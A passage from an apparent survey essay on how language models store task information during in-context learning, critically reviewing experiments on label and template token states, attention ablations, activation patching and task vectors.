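The classifier had an advantage because it learned from 256 labelled texts, while the model had four demonstrations. But the model answered about a third of the queries wrongly even though its state contained enough information to classify most of them. Information in the label-token states could also go unused. A classifier can detect a positive review in the state at "negative", but a later attention head might never read that feature.

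### The difference between two numbers

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, come closer to showing use, because they started with heads that the model needs and traced what those heads take from each position. In their task, the model has to add a constant $k$ that it can work out only from the demonstrations, as in this prompt:

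```
12->19#40->47#5->12#61->68#33->40#27->
```

The correct continuation for the input 27 is 34, since $k$ is 7. The constant $k$ ranged from 1 to 30 and the inputs from 1 to 100. The number 27 gives no hint about $k$, whereas a film review already suggests answers such as "positive".

Llama-3-8B-instruct solved 87% of these prompts with five demonstrations. To find the heads responsible, Hu and colleagues averaged the output of each of its 1,024 heads at the final arrow for each $k$. They then searched for a small set of heads whose combined output would make the model add $k$ when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations. The search found 33 heads. Three of them, in layers 13 and 15, carried most of the information about $k$ and gave 79% accuracy when the other 30 supplied only their average output over all values of $k$.

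The model also depends on these heads in ordinary prompts. Replacing their outputs with the average over all $k$ lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to 20 random groups of three from the other 30 heads left accuracy at 86% or higher in 95% of cases.

A head's output in this model has 128 dimensions, but in each of the three heads, six directions accounted for 97% of the variation between values of $k$. Keeping only those directions reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%. Hu and colleagues found that they could rotate the six directions so that the output along each one followed a wave as $k$ increased, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four shorter waves encode the units digit, so they have the same values at $k=7$ and $k=17$, and the two longer waves distinguish the two numbers.

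In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use simplified regression models to show that if tasks differ along only a few underlying coordinates, the recoverable task information should concentrate in a low-dimensional subspace. They add that finding such a subspace doesn't recover the full circuit.

The next step was to find where in the prompt the heads get $k$. A head's output is a sum over positions, so Hu and colleagues could split it into the contribution of each token:

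$$W\,h = \sum_t \alpha_t \; W\,O\,V\,z_t$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at the final arrow, $z_t$ is the state it reads at position $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the attention on that position. $V$ and $O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $W$ projects onto the six directions. In a prompt whose demonstrations had different constants, both the attention and the size of the extracted signal, $W\,O\,V\,z_t$, were greatest at the answers.

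The signal from each answer also pointed towards the constant added in that example. If the prompt contained `12->19#40->43`, the head would take something like "add 7" from the 19 and "add 3" from the 43. The answer alone doesn't determine the constant, since 19 could equally be 9 + 10. Apart from normalisation, the head applies the same linear map to every state it reads, so earlier layers must already have brought information about the input, 12, to the position of the answer.

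This is the most specific result on what label states hold, and it goes beyond the class of the preceding text. In this task, however, one correct example is enough to determine $k$, so the pairing and the rule are the same thing. In the foo/bar prompt, no single line contains the whole rule. Hu and colleagues also illustrate the tracing with one random prompt. Their plots suggest that the signal comes mostly from the answers, but they give no figure for the share.

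The demonstrations' contributions depend on one another. In the strongest head, the negative correlations between the signals of different demonstrations added up to −2.01 on average, compared with 0.27 for the positive ones. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction: when the signal from one answer is off, the signals from later answers tend to shift in the opposite direction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also describes the model's representation of a task as roughly a sum of small signals from each example, but finds that examples that reveal the task clearly contribute more than ambiguous ones.

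The results were similar in two smaller Llama models and weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen solved 91% of the ordinary prompts, but only 29% when its best three heads were inserted without demonstrations. These heads' signals also peaked at the answers, but sometimes indicated a constant that was off by 10 or 20. Hu and colleagues link this to the way Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats every number below 100 as one token.

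### What remains of string length

A label state might hold something more abstract than a pairing. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, using a task in which LLaMA-7B classified random strings by length. The answer was 0 for strings shorter than six characters (`wkc->0`) and 1 for longer ones. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy. The researchers call the state at each answer a rule vector, partly because copying these states into prompts with random answers restored some of the model's performance.

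Researchers examined what label-token states contain using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In each layer, they kept the two leading directions and measured how far apart the states for different lengths were, relative to the spread within each group. The separation by length was clearest at layer 2 and then gradually faded, while the states for the answers 0 and 1 remained distinct throughout.

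The answers stay separated, as expected, because the tokens themselves are 0 and 1. The fading of length is harder to interpret, because the two leading directions show only a small part of a 4,096-dimensional state. If other information starts to vary more in later layers, length can disappear from these two directions and still be readable from others.

Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to remove length from the answer states. They used demixed PCA, a variant of PCA that looks for directions capturing a chosen property, to find and delete the directions for length. This hurt performance badly in early layers but had little effect in middle layers such as layer 13. Since copying the answer states into other prompts also worked best in the middle layers, they conclude that by then the states encode a high-level abstraction of the rule.

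But the model could do the task with less than that. To use the demonstration `wkc->0`, it may only need to represent at layer 13 that a short string went with 0. A four-letter query can match on "short" whether the earlier string had three letters or five. Removing the exact length would then do little harm, even though the state contained only a coarse class and its label.

The removal experiment can't rule out this simpler reading, because the answer in this task depends entirely on length. A state that still reveals the answer also reveals whether the string had fewer than six characters, so removing all information about length would remove the answer too. The procedure also deletes only certain linear directions, so some finer information about length may have survived.

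More decoding of the same prompts wouldn't find the abstract rule either, because the cutoff was six in every prompt and a probe can't detect a property that never varies. A better test would use some prompts with a cutoff of four and others with a cutoff of seven, all ending with the demonstration `wkc->0`, which is correct under both. If a probe could predict the cutoff from the state at that last 0, the state would contain information beyond its own line. The first label in a prompt could not pass this test, because a three-letter string labelled 0 fits any cutoff above three.

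Results from other tasks make the simpler reading plausible. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* reports that with eight demonstrations, hidden states contract mainly along directions that don't matter for the task. The contraction was stronger than in prompts without demonstrations, even when those prompts included an instruction naming the possible labels. Giving the demonstrations random labels weakened it. The finding isn't specific to label tokens, but it fits the idea that a model drops the exact length when the task requires only "short" or "long".

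When a task does require the exact length, models can keep it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied prompts in which the length of earlier strings determines where the next one should end. Replacing the states at the delimiters that closed the earlier strings with states from a prompt with strings of another length made the model end the new string at roughly that other length. A closing delimiter comes directly after its string, like the arrow in Zheng and colleagues' prompts. Zheng and colleagues analysed only the states at the answers, so the states at the arrows may have kept the exact length after it faded from those at the answers.

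## Cutting off, deleting and keeping token states

To test whether the model uses what a label state contains, researchers block attention or delete tokens and see how the answers change. In the foo/bar prompt, they could stop the first "foo" from attending to the bread sentence, so that the model can't store anything about bread there. They could stop the query from attending to "foo", so that the model can't read what is stored there. Or they could delete "foo" from the prompt, which also changes the states of all later tokens. These interventions can give different results for the same token, and much of the apparent disagreement about label tokens comes from comparing results from different interventions.

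### Labels that cannot look back

Wang and colleagues set every attention weight from a label token to an earlier token to zero in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. This prevented label tokens from collecting information from earlier tokens in those layers. As a control, they isolated randomly chosen non-label words in the same way.

They then compared the model's output with its output on the intact prompt. Label loyalty measures how consistently the model chooses the same label in both runs. Word loyalty compares the five most likely next words in the two runs, $A$ and $B$, using their Jaccard similarity:

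$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If three of the five words match, the two lists contain seven distinct words in total, and $J$ is 3/7, or 0.43. Word loyalty can detect changes that label loyalty does not. For one news article, the model predicted the label "World" in both runs, but its five most likely words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", so word loyalty was zero.

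Isolating the labels in the first five layers changed the output substantially. Isolating the labels in the last five layers or isolating random words made almost no difference. The pattern was similar when the labels had no meaningful connection to the task.

The comparison between early and late layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because information that a label token receives at the last layer can't affect the answer. The random words are a fairer control, but the model may hardly use them. Damaging a state that the model uses does more harm than damaging one it doesn't, regardless of what information the state has collected.

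The isolated labels lost access to the review, the colon, the earlier demonstrations and any attention sink at the start of the prompt, so it is also unclear which of these losses mattered. The first five layers are only about a tenth of GPT2-XL, whereas in Cho and colleagues' experiments the colon took about a third of the model's layers to finish encoding the text. If GPT2-XL works similarly, its labels could hardly have received a finished summary of the review within five layers. The blocking test therefore shows that the model needs normal label states, but not that those states must contain the review's content.

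### Keeping only the labels and the formatting

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the models on the full demonstrations once, saved the states of the label and formatting tokens at every layer, and placed only those states in front of each query. This made the models 1.1 to 2.9 times faster.

| What precedes the query | GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-J label loyalty (%) |
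|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.9 | 56.8 | 100 |
| States of labels and formatting | 45.0 | 55.6 | 89.1 |
| Labels and formatting as plain text | 38.8 | 40.8 | 53.5 |
| States of formatting and random non-label words | 40.0 | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.7 | 52.3 | 71.1 |

GPT-J lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, while GPT2-XL lost 6.9. The most useful comparison is with the plain-text condition, in which the model processed the same words without the reviews. In GPT-J, the saved states did 14.8 points better, so they must have contained useful information from the reviews. The comparison doesn't show whether that information was in the labels or in the formatting.

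The random control is less helpful because replacing the label states with those of other words also removes the names of the possible answers. Guessing evenly among the labels would score about 29% on average across the four datasets, close to GPT-J's 31.5% with random states. Even so, the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3% without any label states. Wang and colleagues chose that set for its high label loyalty, so its score probably overstates how well random states work. Its word loyalty was only 11.4%, compared with 75.0% for the label states.

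The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that label states without the formatting were not enough in preliminary tests. The models tended to output common words such as "the" instead of the labels, and accuracy fell significantly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formatting helps the model identify the kind of output required. The success of the compression is therefore evidence about label and formatting states together. To separate their effects, one could combine label states from the full prompt with formatting states computed without the reviews, and then do the reverse.

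### Content, stopwords and template

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared template tokens with stopwords (punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of") and content tokens (all the other words in the demonstrations' texts).

The labels don't belong to any of these types. Bai and colleagues left them visible throughout the main experiment because Wang and colleagues had already found them important. They also kept the prompt's opening instruction, which names all the possible labels. The experiment therefore compares template tokens with the words of the demonstrations, not with the labels.

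Most of the models were Llama models with 3 to 33 billion parameters, and the others were Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The six classification datasets covered news topics, film reviews, question types, encyclopedia entries and two tests of whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt had four demonstrations. The model first processed the whole prompt normally. The researchers then restricted which of the prompt's token states the query could attend to, without changing the states themselves.

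| Average accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Labels and content | Labels and stopwords | Labels and template | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 19.5 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 7B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 13B | 19.0 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

With only the labels and template visible, the models did almost as well as with the full prompt. The number of template tokens doesn't explain this, since a prompt for the Llama models contained about 221 content tokens on average, but only 53 template tokens and 45 stopwords. When the query in Mistral could attend only to the labels and ten random tokens of one type, accuracy was 58.0% with content tokens, 70.8% with stopwords and 76.3% with template tokens. The types ranked in the same order on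 translation and question answering.

However, the template may not account for all of the gain over having no demonstrations, because the labels become visible at the same time as the template and the main experiment has no condition with the labels alone.

In the opposite test, which hid only the template tokens, average accuracy fell by 23 to 38 points in the Llama models and Mistral. This seems to show that template tokens are indispensable, but there are two reasons to doubt the size of the drop. First, many of the scores are identical to those with only labels and content visible, even though the stopwords should also have been visible. Second, *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), a longer version of the paper, repeats the test on more examples, and OpenLlama then scores 87.2% on film reviews, compared with 52.1% in the main results.

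The line breaks also matter. The main test hid them together with the template. When Bai and colleagues left them visible, the loss shrank from 37.6 to 12.8 points in Llama 7B and ranged from 2.4 to 17.9 points across the seven models. A line break after a label could store the pairing, but it also marks where one example ends and the next begins, and the experiment doesn't separate these two roles.

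### Hiding the labels as well

Bai and colleagues also hid the labels in the condition where only the labels and template had been visible. In the four older Llama models (OpenLlama 3B and Llama 7B, 13B and 33B), average accuracy fell by 28 to 32 points, more than it fell in the same models when the template was hidden but the line breaks stayed visible. The comparison isn't exact, because hiding the labels left the query with only the template and the instruction, whereas the demonstrations' texts were still visible when the template was hidden. Still, these results don't support the idea that template tokens generally matter more than labels.

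The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Accuracy of Llama 33B (%) | No demonstrations | Template only | Labels and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 70.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 |
| Question types (TREC) | 60.6 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 30.2 | 31.0 | 75.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.6 | 17.3 | 95.2 |

Bai and colleagues conclude from the high scores without labels that template tokens can also serve as anchors. But on news topics the model already scored 70.2% with no demonstrations. The instruction names the topics, so the model can classify a match report as "Sports" without an example. The template states added only seven points, which could come from stored examples or from a clearer format.

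On film reviews, a model that guessed between the two labels would get about 50%, so missing information alone can't explain the 17.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the researchers also hid the states at the colons, even though this left fewer tokens visible. Perhaps the colons without their labels made the model continue with something other than a label.

DBPedia gives the clearest indication of what the demonstrations contribute. Four demonstrations can show at most four of its 14 classes, yet Llama 33B answered 78.4% correctly with the full prompt. If the classes are about equally common in the test, most of those correct answers were labels that no demonstration had shown. So the model must have relied mainly on what it already knew about the classes, and the demonstrations helped it answer in the right form.

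The same is probably true of the label states. In Llama 7B, hiding the labels reduced accuracy on DBPedia from 66.2% to 0.2%, even though the instruction still listed all 14 answers. The visible labels apparently prompted the model to give one of the 14 listed answers, including answers that weren't among those labels.

### From the content words to other tokens

Hiding the content tokens from the query cost little, but removing them from the prompt cost much more:

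| Average accuracy (%) | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content present, but hidden from the query | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Content removed from the prompt | 44.3 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 |

The query could not attend to the content words in either condition, so those words must have helped through the states of other tokens. Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens and stopwords collect information from the content. But the labels were visible in both conditions and could have collected it instead. Removing the content also reduces the demonstrations to stray words and punctuation, which may account for some of the drop in performance. The experiment therefore supports the view that the model uses the content indirectly, but it does not show where the model stores it.

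### What makes a template token matter

Bai and colleagues then tested three properties of template tokens: their meaning, their repetition and how they divide the prompt into parts. To remove the meaning, they replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings, using the same strings in every demonstration. Average accuracy fell from 58.0% to 52.6% in OpenLlama 3B, from 74.8% to 15.5% in Llama 7B and from 81.6% to 68.2% in Llama 33B. Swapping the two words reduced accuracy less, although Llama 7B still fell to 49.8%.

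They then used different random strings in each demonstration, so that the template no longer repeated. Accuracy fell further, to 38.8%, 11.6% and 64.2%. To study structure without repetition, they used a single demonstration. Llama 7B's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 10.2% with random strings as the template. With no template, every model scored 0%.

These experiments show what kind of prompt the models can follow, but they are weaker evidence of where the models store task information, because changing "Answer:" to a random string affects how the model processes everything after it, including the labels. In a more relevant test with one demonstration, the researchers kept the random strings in the prompt but stopped the query from attending to most of them, and this often reduced accuracy. The model can therefore use the states of even meaningless tokens.

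The position of template tokens seems to matter too. In Llama 7B on news topics, with only the label and template tokens visible, hiding the word "Article" reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 62.7%, and hiding "Answer" reduced it to 50.8%. "Answer" comes after the text and can attend to it, while "Article" comes before the text and can attend only to earlier demonstrations. The larger drop for "Answer" fits the view that template tokens carry information about the text, but it could also occur because "Answer" is the more obvious sign that a label comes next.

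### Cutting the circuit step by step

Cho and colleagues could cut more selectively, because their proposed circuit (text to colon, colon to label, label to final colon) specifies which connections should matter. They cut each of these connections in the bottom quarter, half, three quarters or all of Llama 3 8B's layers. As controls, they cut the same number of random connections.

The intact model scored 68.55% with four demonstrations and 50.65% without any. Random answers would score 32.50%. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the arrows show the direction in which information would flow.

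| Connection cut | First quarter of layers | First half | All layers | Random control, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text → its colon | −4.98 | −15.82 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text → final colon | −13.87 | −21.10 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Colon → its label | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels → final colon | −5.14 | −10.03 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

All four cuts did more harm than the random ones, which supports the claim that the model uses these connections. But the copy from the colon to the label, the step most closely tied to storage at labels, contributed only 3.4 points. Either the model doesn't rely much on the text's encoding at the label, or that encoding can reach the label by another route. The label can still attend directly to the text, or to the word "sentiment" before the colon, which can attend to the text.

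The connection from the labels to the final colon is more important. Demonstrations raised accuracy by 17.90 points, and cutting this connection removed 10.22 of them, or about 57%. Cho and colleagues had expected the cut to remove the whole gain, because the circuit has no other route from the demonstrations to the answer. They list several bypasses that could explain why some of the gain remained.

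One route is what they call shortcut induction. At each demonstration's colon, the model predicts that demonstration's label from the text before it, as if the prompt ended there. The colon may therefore already hold the result of a lookup, which a later colon can copy without consulting the labels. Cutting all connections between colons reduced accuracy by 1.56 points, so this route seems minor, at least while the others are intact.

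In direct decoding, the output layer uses the query's encoding at the final colon without retrieving anything from the demonstrations. Direct decoding helps to explain how the model can answer without demonstrations, but it can also bias the answer towards certain labels when the encoding is incomplete. Cho and colleagues also suggest that several copies of the circuit run in parallel, in different heads and at overlapping depths. This would help to explain why the damage from cutting the text off from its colon kept growing as they extended the cut into later layers.

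Their ablation left another route open. They stopped only the final colon from attending to the labels, so the words of the query and the "sentiment" before that colon could still attend to them and pass the information on to the colon. Yang and colleagues' finding that task-learning heads attend mainly to the query text would fit this route. Bai and colleagues blocked it in their experiments by restricting the attention of the whole query.

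### Damage without lost storage

Cutting the demonstrations' texts off from their colons lowered accuracy to 37.95%, below the 50.65% that the model reached with no demonstrations. The model could still attend to the whole query, so missing information from the demonstrations can't explain the drop below that level. The altered states must have interfered with the answer. This weakens Cho and colleagues' argument that labels collect little directly from the text, because the large drop may show that abnormal colons are harmful rather than that labels depend on colons for their information.

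Such interference arises partly because attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to template tokens, 0.3 to labels and 0.1 to content. If researchers hide the template before the softmax, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head copies two and a half times as much from the labels and the content. Setting the template's weights to zero after the softmax avoids this, but makes the head's output smaller. In both cases, later layers receive a state unlike those they received in training.

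Hiding an attention sink could do this kind of damage without removing any task information. A side result from Bai and colleagues may be an example. With a longer list of stopwords, the query could attend to more tokens, but accuracy on DBPedia with labels and stopwords fell from 43.0% to 28.9% in Llama 7B and from 50.7% to 27.4% in Llama 13B. They attribute such differences to also hiding a special marker token, which has no content of its own.

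Removing tokens can also take away a model's cue to answer while leaving the information it needs. Removing all template tokens, including those around the query, reduced accuracy to 0% in every model and task. Putting back just the last token of the prompt restored the original performance, which one token could not have done if the information stored across the four demonstrations had been lost. When the researchers removed the template from the demonstrations only, Llama 13B scored 82.1% on news topics, slightly above its usual 81.6%, but 17.5% on film reviews.

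Deletion can also underestimate a token's importance. If the colon and the label both hold a usable encoding of the text, cutting either one may do little harm because the model can still use the other. This could be why Cho and colleagues found such small effects when they cut the colons off from the labels or from one another. They report each cut separately, but testing whether one route can replace the other would require making both cuts at once.

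### Cue, relay or store

The best-supported role of template tokens is to indicate what kind of output should come next. This explains why Wang and colleagues' models favored "the" when they had label states without formatting. It also explains some strange scores in Bai and colleagues' results. With labels and content visible but no template, Llama 2 13B got 0.5% of the news topics right. Random guessing among the four topics would get 25% right, so the model was probably not answering with topics.

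There is also reasonable evidence that template tokens pass on information about the text. The decoding results show that the colon encodes this information well, and the ablations show that the model does much worse when the colon can't attend to the text. It is less certain how much of the information reaches the answer through the labels, given that cutting the colon off from its label had a 3.4-point effect.

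The evidence that template tokens store the task independently is weaker. Line breaks after the labels are the most plausible candidates, since they can attend to complete examples and hiding them appears to hurt performance. But Bai and colleagues used familiar labels and named them in the instruction, so a model could often answer correctly without learning any pairing from the demonstrations. If the labels were foo and bar and there were no instruction, the model would have to get the pairings from the prompt. If it still answered correctly when the query could attend to the template but not to the labels, the template states would have to contain those pairings.

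## Moving states from one prompt to another

Deleting a label state can show that the model depends on it, but not what it contributes. Activation patching tests this more directly by transplanting the state into another prompt. Researchers have transplanted states from the labels and from the last token of the prompt. A single state from the last token can sometimes make a model perform a whole task.

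### A transplant step by step

Take the foo/bar prompt with the bread, the honey and the two film reviews. A transplant at its first label could go like this:

1. Write a twin of the prompt that differs in one place. Here, a film review with the same number of tokens replaces the sentence about bread, but the label after it is still "foo".
2. Run the model on the twin and save the hidden state at the first "foo" after a chosen layer, say layer 15.
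3. Run the model on the original prompt. After layer 15, overwrite the state at the first "foo" with the saved one and let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the answer with the answers from the two intact runs.

A common score is the margin $m$, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The share of the twin's effect that the state carries is

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{twin}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

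Suppose the margin is 1.6 nats on the original prompt and 0.6 on the twin. If the transplant lowers the original prompt's margin to 1.1, the state accounts for half of the effect.

The label token is "foo" in both prompts, so the effect must come from information that earlier layers stored at that token about the preceding text, not from the label's identity. A control prompt replaces the sentence about bread with a different sentence about food. This shows how much the answer changes when the sentence changes but its class does not.

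Transplanting a label state works only at a layer after the model has stored useful information there and before it has copied that information to the final arrow. Transplants at the final arrow become less informative closer to the last layer. The model computes its answer only from the last-layer state at that position, so replacing that state always gives the twin's answer.

### One state at the end of the prompt

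Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that a model compresses its demonstrations into a single state at the last token. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) applies their procedure to simple made-up tasks, such as copying the first of two items joined by an @ sign. The researchers ran the model on 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each and computed a vector for each layer from the states at the final equals sign. To choose the layer for the task vector, they tested each layer on 100 queries with no demonstrations, overwriting the state at the query's equals sign with that layer's vector and measuring how often the model performed the task.

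Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) worked with attention heads instead, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They inserted each head's average output into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. A function vector is the sum of the most effective heads' average outputs, and adding it to the hidden state can make a model perform the task without demonstrations. Hu and colleagues' addition heads and Yang and colleagues' steering experiments use the same basic idea.

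These results are compatible with storage at label tokens. The final position can get information about the demonstrations only through attention, and the attention heads may well read it from the labels. A task vector shows what information has reached the end of the prompt, but not where it was before.

For many of the tasks, the vector also needs to contain little information. A model already knows the capitals of most countries, so the vector only has to indicate "give the capital". In the foo/bar prompt, the vector would have to contain the mapping itself, which exists nowhere else.

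If the model solves the foo/bar prompt by comparing the query with the earlier sentences, there may be no task vector. The comparison leaves a result at the final arrow, such as "foo" for the rice, that changes with the query. Averaging over queries from both classes would mostly cancel these results and leave little more than the list of possible labels.

### Capitals and string lengths

Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of transplant in LLaMA-7B on the string-length task and on a task in which the model names a country's capital. One demonstration is almost enough for capitals, raising accuracy from 0 to 70%, but not for string length, because a single string and its label give little information about where the boundary lies. The figures below come from the 2024 version of the paper, later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*.

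They chose the positions by computing saliency maps with Wang and colleagues' measure. At layer 14, the strongest links in both tasks ran from the demonstrations' answers to the final arrow. Later demonstrations had higher scores than earlier ones in the capital task, but not in the string-length task. They suggest that every demonstration helps to establish the boundary in the string-length task, while one good example can be enough to identify the capital task.

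They first transplanted the state at the final arrow into a prompt without useful demonstrations. On the capitals task, the model then did as well as it did with real demonstrations, as long as the source prompt had three or more demonstrations. On the string-length task, its accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

They then transplanted the states at all the answers into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but different strings and random answers. In the middle layers, this restored much of the model's performance on string lengths, and performance improved as they transplanted states from more demonstrations.

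They repeated the comparison on several tasks that need more than one demonstration. In the digit task, the answer depends on whether a digit is at least 5. In the number-pair task, it depends on whether the second number is at least as large as the first.

| Accuracy of LLaMA-7B (%) | Normal prompt | Final state, averaged over prompts | Final state, one prompt | Answer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
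| String length, letters a and b only | 78 | 61 | 57 | 66 |
| String length, all letters | 72 | 56 | 54 | 63 |
| Digit | 64 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
| Number pair, 8 demonstrations | 57 | 51 | 50 | 53 |
| Number pair, 16 demonstrations | 71 | 56 | 55 | 61 |

The answer states did better than the averaged final state in four of the five rows, by two to seven points. They did two points worse in the digit task, although the paper's text describes them as better in every task. The table gives no error margins, so the two-point gaps in either direction are weak evidence, and the model could barely do the task with eight number pairs anyway. The gaps of five to seven points on the other tasks are more persuasive because they are all in the same direction.

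However, the final state may still contain some information about the rule. On the simpler strings, the normal prompt scores 28 points above chance. Transplanting the answer states recovers 16 of those points, and transplanting the averaged final state recovers 11, so both transplants are missing something.

The comparison also favors the answer states, because it moves one answer state for each demonstration but only one state from the end of the prompt. A fairer comparison would transplant the same number of states from the arrows or the separators between demonstrations. If those worked equally well, the result would be evidence that task information is stored across the demonstrations, but not that labels have a special role.

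The answer transplant's 66% accuracy is better evidence for storage than its lead over the task vector. If the states carried only the identities 0 and 1, the receiving prompt would contain random pairings, because each label would follow an unrelated string. To reach 66%, the model must have received some information about the original strings along with their labels. The transplant therefore transferred pairings, although the information about each string could be only a coarse "short" or "long", as the decoding experiments on the same states already suggested.

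The best layers for transplanting states also differed between the tasks. With capitals, they were earlier for the answer states than for the final state. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the information is first spread over the answers and then converges at the final arrow. They found no such shift with string lengths, which is expected if the model reads the answer states separately for each query and never assembles a general rule at the end.

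Other papers also find that a single vector isn't always enough. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) reports that complex tasks in Llama-3-8B rely on several vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong et al., 2026) predicts from theory that a task vector can't represent high-rank mappings, which vary along many independent directions, and confirms this in practical models.

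### Replacing many positions at once

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tests whether inserting a state from one task into a prompt for another makes the model switch to the first task. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and classifying its sentiment. Each prompt had five demonstrations in the form "Input: X" and "Output: Y". They averaged the state at a given position over ten prompts for one task, inserted the average at the same position in prompts for another, and checked which task the output fitted.

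Moving the state at the last token of the demonstrations, a separator or the first token of the query never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. At layer 14, the model still performed the original task 93 to 97% of the time. Yet a probe could identify the task perfectly at the first two positions from layer 4 onwards, and its accuracy at the first query token peaked at 83.3%.

The tasks were easy for the probe to tell apart because their outputs look different. A digit suggests the letter-counting task, and a word in capitals suggests the capitals task. At the last demonstration token, the probe already scored 75% at layer 0, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight tasks. Its success at later layers therefore doesn't show that the model had stored an abstract description of the task at that token.

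The failed transplants don't refute Hendel and colleagues either, because the experiment never replaced the state at the prompt's last token, where they found task vectors. The test was also harder, because these states went into a prompt with five intact demonstrations of another task, whereas a task vector goes into a query with no demonstrations to contradict it.

Transplanting states at many positions gave a very different result. In one pair of tasks, the receiving prompt demonstrated repeating a word, and the inserted states came from the capitals task. Replacing the states of every demonstration token at layer 8 made the model write the query word in capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the states in the output portions worked 94% of the time. But these portions, about 19 tokens across five demonstrations, include the word "Output" and its colon as well as the labels, so the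 result doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the template.

With every demonstration token replaced at layer 8, 43 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks showed no transfer. The entries in the full table average about 12%, although the paper elsewhere gives a mean of 16.7%. Seven pairs reached 50% or more, all of them among four tasks: capitals, repetition, counting letters and doubling a number.

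Even some of the successes may be trivial. Transplanting states from the capitalization task to the doubling task worked every time, but capitalizing a number doesn't change it, so the model may only have copied the number. In another test, the states came from a task that repeats a word once, and the receiving prompts asked for a given number of copies. The transplant counted as a success every time that number was two, and never when it was three or four. Both tasks have the same right answer when the number is two, so the model could score 100% by ignoring the transplant. The result therefore can't support the claim that the states specify the number of output tokens, though the researchers take it as strong evidence.

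The researchers describe what moves as an output template that is spread over the demonstrations. They base this partly on how transfer grew with the number of output positions they replaced, averaged over three successful pairs:

| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

They infer from the sharp rise that each position contributes necessary information, but their noise experiment suggests otherwise. Adding strong noise to any single demonstration position had no effect on accuracy, while noise at the query position reduced it by 53 to 100%. If every demonstration position held necessary information about the task, damaging one should have reduced accuracy.

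Competition between the two tasks explains both results more simply. After a transplant at ten of the 19 positions, the other nine still come from the original task, as do all the input portions. The original task may keep determining the model's answer until almost none of its output states are left. Each demonstration could then hold enough information on its own, even though the transplant has to replace the states of nearly all of them. Transplanting the states of a single demonstration into a prompt whose other labels are random would help check this, because no consistent task would compete with it. Zheng and colleagues' use of random answers comes close to this test.

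The tests with different sentiment labels relate more clearly to label tokens. When the source prompts used "positive" and "negative" and the receiving prompts used "good" and "bad", the transplant worked 100% of the time. It worked 95% of the time in the other direction. With plus and minus signs in place of "good" and "bad", the rates were 55% and 25%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes a general sentiment template separately from the label words. But elsewhere in the paper, a transplant works if the output fits the source task. If the same is true here, the model must have answered "positive" in a prompt that used "good", so the label words moved too, and the transplant may have changed only the list of possible answers.

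### The kind of answer and the particular answer

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tries to separate a task's schema, the kind of answer it requires, from its bindings, the specific pairings in the prompt. In one task, the demonstrations pair names with sports. The schema is "give a sport," and "Tim goes with basketball" is a binding. The distinction resembles the one between task recognition and task learning.

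To move the schema, Kim took a prompt that pairs names with foods and saved the output of a late feed-forward layer at the last token. (A feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately.) When Kim put this output into a prompt about sports, the model's probabilities shifted towards food words in every trial.

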